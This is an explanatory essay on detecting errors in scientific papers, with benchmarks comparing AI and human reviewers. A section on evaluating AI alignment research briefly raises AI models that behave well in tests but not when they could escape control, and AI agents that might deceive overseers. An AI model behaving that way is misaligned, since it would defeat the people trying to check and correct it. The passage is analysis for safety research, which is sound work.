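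In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266 (12%) and verified at least one claim in 51%. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Some participants tested claims only on a limited scale, so a failure could reflect the smaller test rather than an error in the paper.

For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Unless the teams tested different versions of a claim, at least one team in each conflict must have been wrong. A reproduction is itself research and can contain errors, so it may need checking before anyone uses it to criticise the original paper.

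### Rewriting it independently

To find a bug that produces the same wrong result on every run, a checker can write new code to analyze the same data. Unlike replication, this doesn't require new data, which in the hospital example would mean new patients. A checker can also rewrite only part of the code and rerun the rest. For example, the benchmark *From Reproduction to Replication* removes key functions from a paper's code and asks AI agents to write replacements that reproduce the results.

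The person or agent rewriting the analysis should not know the original result. Someone who knows that the original result was 95% may keep adjusting the new script until it gives 95%. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) designed a system for social science that prevents this. AI agents receive the original data and a description of the methods extracted from the paper, but never see the paper, its code or its results. The system then compares each number in the new tables with the original and tries to trace the cause of any difference.

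Finding the cause matters because a difference could come from a bug in the original code, a bug in the new code or a vague description of the methods. Agreement can be misleading too. The hospital paper doesn't specify whether the authors set aside the test data before or after copying records. An agent that copied records before setting aside the test data would also get about 95%, so two independently written scripts would agree on the wrong answer.

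## Why are conceptual errors, omissions and false findings harder to detect?

The leak in the hospital script is hard to notice, but a checker can find it by reading the right two lines of code. Other faults aren't visible in a study's files, because the numbers, code and logs can all agree even when the study measures the wrong thing, leaves out something readers need to know, or honestly reports a result that was due to chance. A checker can find these faults only by comparing the study with something outside it, such as knowledge of the subject, an idea of what a complete paper would contain, or new data.

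### Conceptual errors

The survey of home working confuses the effect of working from home with the effect of seniority, and it could easily have other conceptual errors. If employees answered the questions with a manager nearby, the measure would be invalid, because their answers may show what they dared to say rather than how satisfied they were. The conclusion is also too broad, because it is about people in general but the data come from 120 employees of one firm.

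A checker can notice within a minute, and without special knowledge, that a general claim rests on a single firm. The problem with seniority is harder to notice because the paper never mentions seniority. A checker has to ask what else differs between the two groups, and answering that requires knowing how firms decide who may work from home. The author needed the same knowledge to design the study well, and with it would probably have recorded each person's seniority. A checker who knows no more than the author is likely to overlook the same things.

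A checker who does have the knowledge may need only a few minutes. They may have spent years learning how such firms work, but they can apply that knowledge to many papers. The time needed to find a conceptual error therefore depends heavily on who is checking.

### A disputed cosmology paper

A dispute in 2026 shows how quickly the right person can find a fault that others have missed. In June, *Nature* published a paper by the physicists Francesco Sylos Labini and Marco Galoppo that challenged the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is about the same everywhere and in every direction on large enough scales. They analysed a galaxy map from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). They found structures with preferred directions on scales of up to about a gigaparsec (3.3 billion light years), according to *Anisotropic structures identified on a cosmic scale* (2026),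 a statement from Sylos Labini's institute, CREF.

Other experts doubted the result before anyone knew what was wrong with it. In *Fundamental principles of the universe called into question by two physicists*, the journalist Joseph Howlett (2026) quotes the astrophysicist David Spergel, who said that if the claim were true, the oldest light in the universe would vary about a hundred times more than it does. The cosmologist John Peacock said the claim seemed to conflict with other results from the same DESI data. These objections made it likely that the result was wrong, but they didn't show where the mistake was.

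About a week after publication, the cosmologist Till Sawala posted a diagnosis. Sawala (2026), in *The local galaxy distribution does not violate the cosmological principle*, argues that the map used the wrong kind of distance. A galaxy's luminosity distance is the distance calculated from how bright it looks. Because the expansion of the universe makes distant galaxies look fainter, this is larger than the comoving distance, which cosmologists use to map where galaxies are. The two differ by a factor of 1 + *z*, where *z* is the redshift, a measure of how much the expansion has stretched the galaxy's light. Cosmologists also often state distances in a unit that depends on *h*, the universe's expansion rate divided by a reference value. The correct conversion is:

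comoving distance (in *h*⁻¹ megaparsecs) = luminosity distance (in megaparsecs) × *h* / (1 + *z*)

This conversion appears to be missing from Sylos Labini and Galoppo's data, which would make every distance too large by a factor of (1 + *z*) / *h*. With *h* = 0.681, the factor is 1.47 for the nearest galaxies and 1.82 at the far edge of the region Sawala examined. The Sloan Great Wall, a well-known structure with a redshift of about 0.08, is about 235 units away, but the error would place it at about 373 (235 × 1.08 / 0.681). Sawala identified an enlarged and slightly distorted copy of it near the centre of the published map.

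Enlarging the map affects the conclusion because galaxies cluster more strongly over short distances than over long ones. If a clump that is really 100 units across appears to be 160 across, there seems to be too much structure on large scales. The factor also increases with distance, so it stretches the map unevenly and can make it appear to have preferred directions that don't exist.

A separate problem was that the simulations used for comparison contained dark matter particles instead of galaxies. Galaxies form mainly where matter is densest, so they cluster more than matter as a whole. A simulation of dark matter alone therefore underestimates how much structure the standard model predicts. When Sawala used the corrected distances and a simulation with realistic galaxies, the DESI data matched the standard model.

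Comparing galaxies with dark matter is a conceptual error. The wrong distance could be another if the authors misunderstood the quantity, or a slip if they knew the difference and mislabelled a column.

Experts did not all notice the same fault. In *Structures on Gigaparsec Scales?* (2026), a cosmologist describes being puzzled by the simulated catalogues after a quick look at the paper, but learning of the distance error only from Sawala's preprint. *Nature*'s two referees had let both problems through. Sawala thinks the distance error came from an earlier paper by Sylos Labini and Tibor Antal, which another journal had published. In Howlett's *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake* (2026), Sawala says that he might not have caught the distance error as a referee either, because reviewers are usually experts in only some parts of a paper. Daniel Eisenstein,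 a cosmologist at Harvard, also doubts that a reviewer should have been expected to catch it.

Confirming the error is much easier than finding it. The conversion fits on one line, and Sawala published a notebook that reproduces every figure from public data. But researchers can still question whether an error in their paper matters. Sylos Labini objected that Sawala had analysed how patchy the structures are, not how they are oriented. Sawala replied that the mistakes affect both. He had also measured orientation with the original authors' code, and the DESI data again matched the simulation.

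Researchers can also test the conclusion without looking for errors in the paper. Howlett, Giani and colleagues (2026), in *The scale of homogeneity in DESI Data Release 1*, counted the neighbours of nearly 5 million galaxies and quasars within spheres of increasing size. If galaxies are spread evenly, the count grows in proportion to the sphere's volume. The distribution came within 1% of this pattern at 94 to 143 units, depending on the type of galaxy and the method, far below a gigaparsec. The result supports the cosmological principle, but it took dozens of researchers and more than a thousand simulated catalogues, while Sawala's paper has a single author.

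Sawala's week may still underestimate the time needed to find the error, because it leaves out everyone who read the paper and missed it. Suppose each expert reader has a 2% chance of noticing the wrong distance. Two referees would then have about a 4% chance of catching it, while 200 readers would have a 98% chance. On average it would take 50 readers to find the error, or 150 hours of reading if each spends three hours on the paper. The authors did not post a preprint before publication, and Sawala believes that someone would have caught the mistake if they had.

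### Omissions

An omission, unlike a conceptual error such as using the wrong distance, leaves nothing in the paper to look at. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested whether AI systems notice omissions and other faults. With help from Claude, Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, including faulty statistics, invalid measures and overly general conclusions.

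The AI systems found the errors in the first version of the test too easily, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One paper lost a statistical transformation that its meta-analysis required, and another lost the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome. The systems then reviewed the edited papers, and an AI judge decided which of their comments matched a planted error.

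| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.042 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.045 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.042 |
| Refine | 57 | 305 | about $8.77 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.057 |
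| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.077 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.001 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Refine and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing tools, and the others are general-purpose models. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, and newer models have overtaken several of them. With only 100 errors, differences of a few points mean little.

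Using several different systems helped much more than using one system repeatedly. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Refine cost about 200 times as much per error as GPT-5.5, but it found more of the errors GPT-5.5 had missed than any other system did.

The costs in the table cover only the reviews. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the best system's 512 comments would need 85 hours, or 72 minutes for each planted error caught. Some of the other comments must have pointed to real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't measure how many did or how many were false alarms.

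All eleven systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. If the systems had missed errors independently, and all the errors had been equally hard to find, the chance of all eleven missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would probably have caught all 100. The seven misses therefore suggest that the systems tend to miss the same kind of error.

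In one of the seven cases, Litvak had deleted the authors' statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and their assurance that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the best one. No system pointed out the omission. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about it, but the benchmark had no human reviewers for comparison.

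An inserted mistake usually conflicts with something else in the paper, such as a number in a table. But if someone deletes a sentence, the text around it may still read smoothly. A checker then has to think of what should be there, which is closer to writing a paper than to reading one. The survey of home working does not mention the employees' seniority, commutes or eye colour, or the weather, and nothing in the text shows which of these matter.

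Language models have trouble noticing missing text even when they don't need to know what a paper should contain. In a test Litvak describes, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models both an original document and an edited copy and asked which parts had been removed. The models did badly, although an ordinary file-comparison program can do this almost instantly. One likely reason is that models are better at examining words that are present than at noticing that words are missing. The models in Litvak's own test had a harder task, because they saw only the edited version.

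A checklist can turn some omissions into easy questions. "Do the authors state that they reported every measure?" takes seconds to check, and an AI system given this question would probably notice the deleted assurance. But a checklist covers only what its writers anticipated. A general one for psychology probably wouldn't include how one particular study combined its four questions into a score.

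Finding an omission also doesn't show whether the study is wrong. Litvak's deletions made the papers incomplete without changing the research, so the authors could have fixed them by restoring a sentence. In a real paper, a missing disclosure might be an oversight or hide nine failed analyses, and a checker usually has to ask the authors which it is.

### False findings honestly reported

A complete paper with a sound design and correct calculations can still report an effect that does not exist. Suppose researchers make no mistakes in testing 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their studies detect 80% of real effects and use the usual 5% significance threshold, 80 true results and 45 false ones will be significant. If the researchers publish all 125, 36% of the published findings will be false.

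The 125 papers may contain nothing that distinguishes the false findings from the true ones, so a checker may have to repeat every study. If the new studies are large enough to detect nearly every real effect, they will expose about 43 of the 45 false findings, because about two will be significant again by chance. The checker therefore has to run about three studies for each false finding exposed, each larger than the original. But the original researchers ran eight studies for each one they published. Even if every repeat is more than twice as large as the original study, checking the 125 findings takes less work than obtaining them did.

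Repeating experiments can also take years. Errington, Denis and colleagues explain in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012, with referees approving each protocol before the work began. According to eLife's *Reproducibility Project*, the project took eight years and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, which is 26% of the experiments planned.

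Much of this time went into working out what the original researchers had done. Center for Open Science's *Project Overview* reports that open data were available for only 2% of the experiments, and that no paper described a protocol completely. The team had to ask for key materials for 70% of the experiments. For 32% of them, the original authors did not reply or were "not at all helpful", as The Wire Science puts it. The preparations went over budget, and the team could publish only 29 approved plans. Once laboratory work started, two-thirds of the protocols needed changes before the experiments could be completed, which added costs and delays.

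The project neither confirmed nor refuted the 143 experiments it never completed. The missing details are themselves omissions, and they made it harder to tell whether the findings were false. An original author who still has the protocol and cells could repeat an experiment with much less work than an outsider, but has less reason to try.

SCORE, the programme that tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences, completed many more replications. Its researchers analysed nearly 3,900 articles and attempted to replicate findings from 164, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that they tested 274 claims and found a significant result in the same direction as the original for 151 (55%).

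The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, down from 0.25 in the original studies. A correlation of 0.25 means that one variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, while 0.10 means 1%. Some decline was likely because the researchers chose only positive results, which tend to overestimate effects.

Even with new data, whether a finding has replicated depends on how replication is defined. One comparison of 13 ways of judging success, such as whether the new result is significant or how close it is to the original, found that the estimated success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A failed replication may only make a finding less likely to be true, while an arithmetic error can be shown with proof that everyone can accept.

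SCORE also studied how well people and machines can predict which findings will replicate. Good predictions would let researchers expose false findings with fewer new studies, by repeating the most doubtful studies first. In the example of 125 findings, suppose predictions narrowed the search to 60, including 40 of the 45 false ones. Researchers would then need about one and a half new studies per false finding exposed, instead of about three. They would still need the new data, because 20 of the 60 suspected findings would be true.

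### Can people evaluate AI alignment research?

Some plans for AI safety depend on people noticing conceptual errors, omissions and false findings in AI alignment research. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* proposes building an AI system that can make more progress on alignment than people can, and having people evaluate its research. The proposal assumes that evaluating this research is easier than producing it. Jan Leike extends this assumption to academic research in general in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that because evaluation is easier, automating parts of alignment research could give people a lot of leverage.

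The cosmology dispute gives this view some support. Few people had noticed the wrong distance, but once Sawala explained it, any cosmologist could follow the argument. If an AI system can point out a fault as Sawala did, people may need only enough expertise to confirm it. This works less well when confirmation also requires judgment. In a post on X, Leike acknowledges that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He presents this as a reason to have AI research agents work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. Progress there could let the agents move on to vaguer problems that people can supervise only weakly.

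In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can check it. He is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods such as proofs. An experiment might test whether a new training method makes a model lie less often. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research, which could include an argument about whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so if it had the power to escape control. Carlsmith suggests automating large amounts of the more easily checked work first, then using the results to help automate the conceptual work safely. He thinks there is "a real shot" at success, but also that failure is plausible.

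Carlsmith adds in the comments on the essay that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating claims. Their record is worse in philosophy and in predicting the future. Experiments still require conceptual judgment, because researchers have to understand what they are trying to measure well enough to notice when one test measures it better than another. In the survey of home working, for example, collecting more data wouldn't help if the four questions didn't measure job satisfaction.

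Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic about this kind of judgment. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria for success and that human judgment on them is systematically flawed. One such task is choosing what to measure. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would, so they have to study substitutes such as honesty. Another is deciding which lines of research to pursue and whether the work as a whole is broad enough, since a field can have omissions just as a paper can.

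Bowkis and colleagues think these problems would remain even if the AI agents were not trying to deceive anyone. The agents' work could contain undetected systematic errors, leaving people with a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because additional studies may repeat them. If 100 studies all use the same poor measure of honesty, their agreement is weak evidence that the AI is safe.

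John Wentworth's doubts about delegation in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* apply here too, because the properties people can check may not include everything that matters. For example, an AI company could ask for a model that passes a set of honesty tests and easily confirm that it does, but it would be harder to confirm that the model is honest in situations nobody tested.

Leike and Carlsmith both accept that some alignment research is hard to evaluate. They disagree with the pessimists partly about whether the work that is easier to check can make the rest checkable. Carlsmith's comparison with established sciences is strongest where researchers can run an experiment and learn from the result. In cancer biology, for example, new data can eventually expose a false finding, even if it takes eight years. Bowkis and colleagues' objection is strongest for claims about how an advanced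 AI would behave when it could cause serious harm. If a claim that such an AI is safe were false, the most informative new data would come from the situation that the research is supposed to prevent.

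## What share of known errors do AI checkers find, and at what price?

The best-known measurement of human reviewers' recall comes from a 2008 study by Sara Schroter and co-authors. They inserted nine major and five minor errors, such as a faulty method of assigning patients to groups, into each of three reports of randomised trials. They asked 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to review the papers without telling them about the changes.

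According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, or 29%. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for one of the papers, so it was not unusual for one reviewer to find one major error and another to find four. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

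Human reviews also take time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* includes a *BMJ* trial in which reviews took an average of 109 minutes without reviewer training and 117 with it. If Schroter's reviewers also needed 109 minutes, their reviews took about 42 minutes per major error found. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of noticing any given major error, independently of the other reviewers, two reviewers would find about half of them. Finding 96% would take ten reviewers and about 18 hours of work. In reality it would take more reviewers, because most would miss the errors that are harder to notice.

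### Fifteen models on the same test

In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint that repeats this test with 15 language models. Гоменюк's *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the share of errors found at 53% to 99% for the models and about 27% for the human reviewers. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish report, lists Claude Opus 5.5 as the best model both overall, at 96%, and on newer papers, at 99%. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% of the errors and GPT-6 Luna 86%.

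Schroter's study has been public for 18 years, so a model might have learned the answers in training. Rust's team therefore added randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the newer trials, so it can't have relied on having memorised the old papers. It may still have benefited from having learned in training which types of error Schroter chose.

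The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes. Even if Opus 5.5 was the slowest, it took about a seventh of the 109 minutes a *BMJ* reviewer spent and found more than three times as many errors, which made it more than 20 times faster per error found.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because their job was to advise a journal, and a reviewer who has already found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for a third. But the difference is too large for this to explain all of it, and journals rely on reviewers who work this way.

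The errors also suit a checker that knows the standard advice on clinical trials. Гоменюк says the models can draw attention to biased assignment to groups, ethical approval and the assessment of treatment effects, matters on which medical researchers have written long checklists. Гоменюк adds that an error in a paper doesn't necessarily mean the study is fundamentally flawed, and recommends treating the models more like a spellchecker than a replacement for reviewers.

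### Economics papers and the falling price of recall

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed a checker for the 1,000 economics papers their project had generated. To compare candidate checkers, they first wrote CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a codebook of the errors that a study of a policy's effects can contain. Their results use version 0.92, and they expect to keep revising the codebook.

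They use an imaginary paper to illustrate what a checker should be able to verify. The paper claims to use data from the US Census Bureau and a two-way fixed effects regression, a method that removes both permanent differences between places and changes that affect all places at once. It reports that a policy raised an outcome by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. A checker with the data and script could find out whether each of these statements is true. It is harder to settle whether the policy *caused* the increase, because the comparison may be confounded.

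The main CRED test uses papers with a single known error, and recall on it has risen quickly.

| Date | Best recall | Errors missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, first reasoning models | About 30% | About 700 |
| February 2026 | About 83% | About 170 |
| July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% | 10 |

The share of errors missed fell to about a quarter in the first of these intervals, almost a year, and then to about a seventeenth in five months. Going further may be harder. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott refer to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", the idea that each additional nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes as much work as all the nines before it.

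The price of finding a given share of the errors has fallen even faster. The lowest price of finding half of them fell about 90-fold in a year, halving roughly every eight weeks. For 20% of the errors, it fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of several models, most of them with open weights that anyone can download, were especially good value.

The 99% figure applies only to papers with one error. Recall falls when a paper contains more, and careless work seldom contains exactly one mistake. If a checker finds each of five errors with 99% probability, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of finding all five. At 90% per error, the chance is 59%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 combinations of models and settings on single errors but only 18 on pairs of errors, and those 18 don't yet include every new model.

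The checkers' confidence scores are also unreliable. If a checker is 95% confident that each of 200 papers is sound, and its confidence is well calibrated, about ten of them will contain an error, and an editor can decide whether that risk is acceptable. If 40 do, the score doesn't help the editor choose which papers to send to a human reviewer. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that current scores are too poorly calibrated for this purpose. People therefore have to check either every paper or a random sample, even though the AI has probably judged most of them correctly.

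### Which errors checkers miss

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports recall by type of error. The researchers made three altered copies of each of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. An AI model planted four errors in nearly every copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general" error, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors.

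The errors come in three levels of severity. In a blatant numerical error, an abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies when the paper analyses 14. In a subtle one, a table lists 47,269 galaxies instead of 47,279. The abstract gives the total as approximately 290,000, so a difference of ten doesn't contradict it. Nobody could find this error by reading unless another number in the paper depends on the exact count.

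Twelve systems reviewed the altered copies and an unaltered copy of each paper. Three AI judges from different companies decided which planted errors each review had found. Most of the systems in the table are single requests to one model. The short prompt is a one-sentence request for a referee report, while the detailed prompt has almost 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers. Skepthical, built by the benchmark's researchers, combines models from three companies, reads the cited papers and checks formulas and numbers with code. Each cell gives the percentage for astrophysics first and machine learning second.

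| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 | 3 / 4 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 | 3 / 13 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 | 4 / 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 | 5 / 12 |
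| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 | 6 / 23 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 | 9 / 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 | 1 / 6 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 | 7 / 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 | 7 / 4 |

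Three publicly available reviewing tools did worse than the leading systems. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, tested only on astrophysics, found 41% of the errors, and two small open models trained for reviewing or error detection found less than 3%.

Citation errors were the hardest to find, especially in astrophysics. If a paper misquotes a published figure of 14.3% as 16.5%, the sentence looks fine to anyone who doesn't open the source. Skepthical leads because it opens the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but its logs show that it never did.

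Without opening any sources, models found many more citation errors in machine learning than in astrophysics, partly because their built-in knowledge of the machine-learning literature seems better. The machine-learning errors were also easier to catch. The researchers judged that someone familiar with the field could spot 14 of the 45 without reading the source, compared with four of the 45 in astrophysics.

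Access to tools helped only when the prompt led the agent to use them. With the short prompt, Claude Code just read the paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the numerical errors, more than any other system.

To limit costs, Skepthical's citation module selects at most ten important statements per paper, then up to three more that look suspicious. It usually missed citation errors because it had not selected the sentences containing them, and the module for numbers failed mostly for the same reason. Choosing which statements to check was therefore a bigger obstacle than comparing a statement with its source or redoing a sum. A checker doesn't know, as the producer does, which numbers were copied in a hurry, so it has to guess or check them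 all.

The false-alarm rate is the share of a system's flags on unaltered papers that AI judges considered clearly false. It was below 10% for most systems, but the judges rejected 30% of flags about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. These rates are less certain than the recall figures, because the judges had no answer key for the unaltered papers and often disagreed about whether a general criticism was valid.

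A checker that scores 71% or 81% is far from able to certify that a paper is free of errors. Each altered copy contains one error of each type, and whether a system found one error in a paper did little to predict whether it would find another. Skepthical's four scores for astrophysics therefore imply that it found all four errors in only about 23% of the copies (0.47 × 0.80 × 0.74 × 0.82). The same calculation gives about 40% for GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt on machine learning.

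Combining different checkers could raise these scores considerably. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code found 91%. Whether one missed an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did, so together they would miss about 2% (0.20 × 0.09). On citations, where they also overlapped little, the two together would find about 61%.

### The price of finding an error

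An AI review costs very little. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper. A single request with the detailed prompt cost $0.55 on average and took about two minutes. Claude Code with the same prompt would have cost $1.73 at ordinary prices and took just under nine minutes.

On average, Skepthical cost about $1.16 for each planted error it found, Claude Code about $0.96 and the single requests a little under $0.40. Using Skepthical instead of a single request cost about $112 more across the 60 copies and found about 38 more errors. Each additional error therefore cost roughly $3, which is still much less than the cost of 42 minutes of a medical reviewer's time.

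The price per error found depends heavily on how many errors the papers contain. GPT-5.5 cost only about four cents per error in Litvak's benchmark, partly because Litvak planted ten errors in every paper. If only one paper in ten contains a serious error, a checker has to review ten papers on average to encounter one. At $2.41 per paper and 71% recall, each serious error found would cost about $34. These prices don't include the time an expert needs to confirm each reported error.

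### Why the scores differ so much

Checkers have improved so fast that the date of a test often matters more than its design. The best score on FLAWS, Xi and colleagues' benchmark, was 39.1% in 2025. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but later models produced the 99% on CRED (Codex 5.6 Sol) and the 96% in Rust's study (Claude Opus 5.5). New models alone more than tripled the best score on CRED in eighteen months.

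Models from the same period can differ widely in the share of errors they find. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about 50 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in both fields. Rust's 15 models found between just over half and nearly all of the errors. A journal that chose its checker by price or convenience could get much lower recall than the headline figures.

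Telling a checker what to look for can close much of this gap. The detailed prompt raised Gemini's recall by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning. A 471-word version that named the four kinds of error, with a short example of each, gave most of the average improvement, but it raised the false-alarm rate in astrophysics to between 17% and 27% for the single models. If a benchmark's prompt lists the categories of its planted errors, the results may also overstate how well a checker would find kinds of error that nobody had thought to list. CRED has a similar limitation, since it measures how well checkers find the errors its codebook defines.

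Severity affected recall less, and less consistently, than one might expect. For numbers in astrophysics, average recall rose from 54% for subtle errors to 72% for blatant ones. For general issues in machine learning, it was 71% for subtle errors, 45% for clear ones and 81% for blatant ones, because the subtle errors were things like typos, which are harmless but easy to spot, while the clear ones included descriptions of evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. Since harmless errors can be easy to find, a high score made up mostly of typos would be of little use.

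The number of errors in each paper could also explain part of the difference between CRED and *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. CRED suggests that recall is lower when a paper contains several errors, and each altered copy in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* contains four. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* checked whether a blatant error distracts a checker from a subtle one in the same copy, and found no clear sign of this. But it had no copies with only one error, so it could not test whether the mere presence of the other three affected recall.

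Most of these scores also depend on AI judges, which have to decide whether a vague comment counts as finding a specific error. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, one of its researchers repeated 132 of these decisions without knowing the judges' verdicts and agreed with 127. In the other five, the judges had credited a system with finding an error when the researcher thought it had not. This raised average recall in that paper from 31% to 35%. Such leniency would matter less for a score near 99%, since the judges have to accept almost every review to produce one.

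Judges might also favour their own company's models. Rust's team used two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, as judges, and another Anthropic model came first. The judges did not know which model had written each review, and they had a fixed answer key. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that judges were no more generous to reviews by their own company's models than other judges were. That makes favouritism in Rust's study less likely, although it used different judges.

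A model's verdict can also depend on how someone accesses the model. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) gave language models excerpts from methods sections and found that the same excerpt could receive different verdicts in a company's consumer product and through its API. The models almost never gave false reassurance, even when the user sounded confident, but they often recommended revising sound methods. A researcher who pastes a paper into a chat window can't assume that a benchmark's recall or false-alarm rate will apply.

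Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because they usually conflict with something else in the paper, while an author who misunderstands a method tends to make the same mistake throughout. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) avoids this problem by testing models on papers withdrawn from arXiv. Google's PAT found about 90% of the equation and proof errors in SPOT, so high recall is possible on natural errors too. But somebody had already found those errors, so they were probably easier to find than the average error.

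### A better review may not find more errors

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared the quality of AI and human reviews. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers, written between 2019 and 2026 for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

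Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a prompt written for an AI and searched the web about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews on topics it had chosen for each paper beforehand. It judged the AI reviews better on every criterion, and they contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews did.

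An AI judge may favor the way other AI models write, so King and Worthington also asked people to compare the reviews. Three former editors of well-known journals chose the AI review in 26 of 30 blind comparisons, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) also reports that the AI judge and the editors both preferred the AI reviews in most cases. Three editors are a small sample, but their choices make it less likely that the result only reflects the AI judge's bias.

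Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In early results from BMJ journals presented at the Peer Review Congress, AI reviews scored 4.0 for constructiveness, compared with 3.0 for human reviews.

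None of these comparisons measures recall, because nobody knew which errors the papers contained. The low rate of incorrect claims in King and Worthington's AI reviews is closer to a measure of precision, since a review can avoid false statements and still miss the most serious flaw in a paper.

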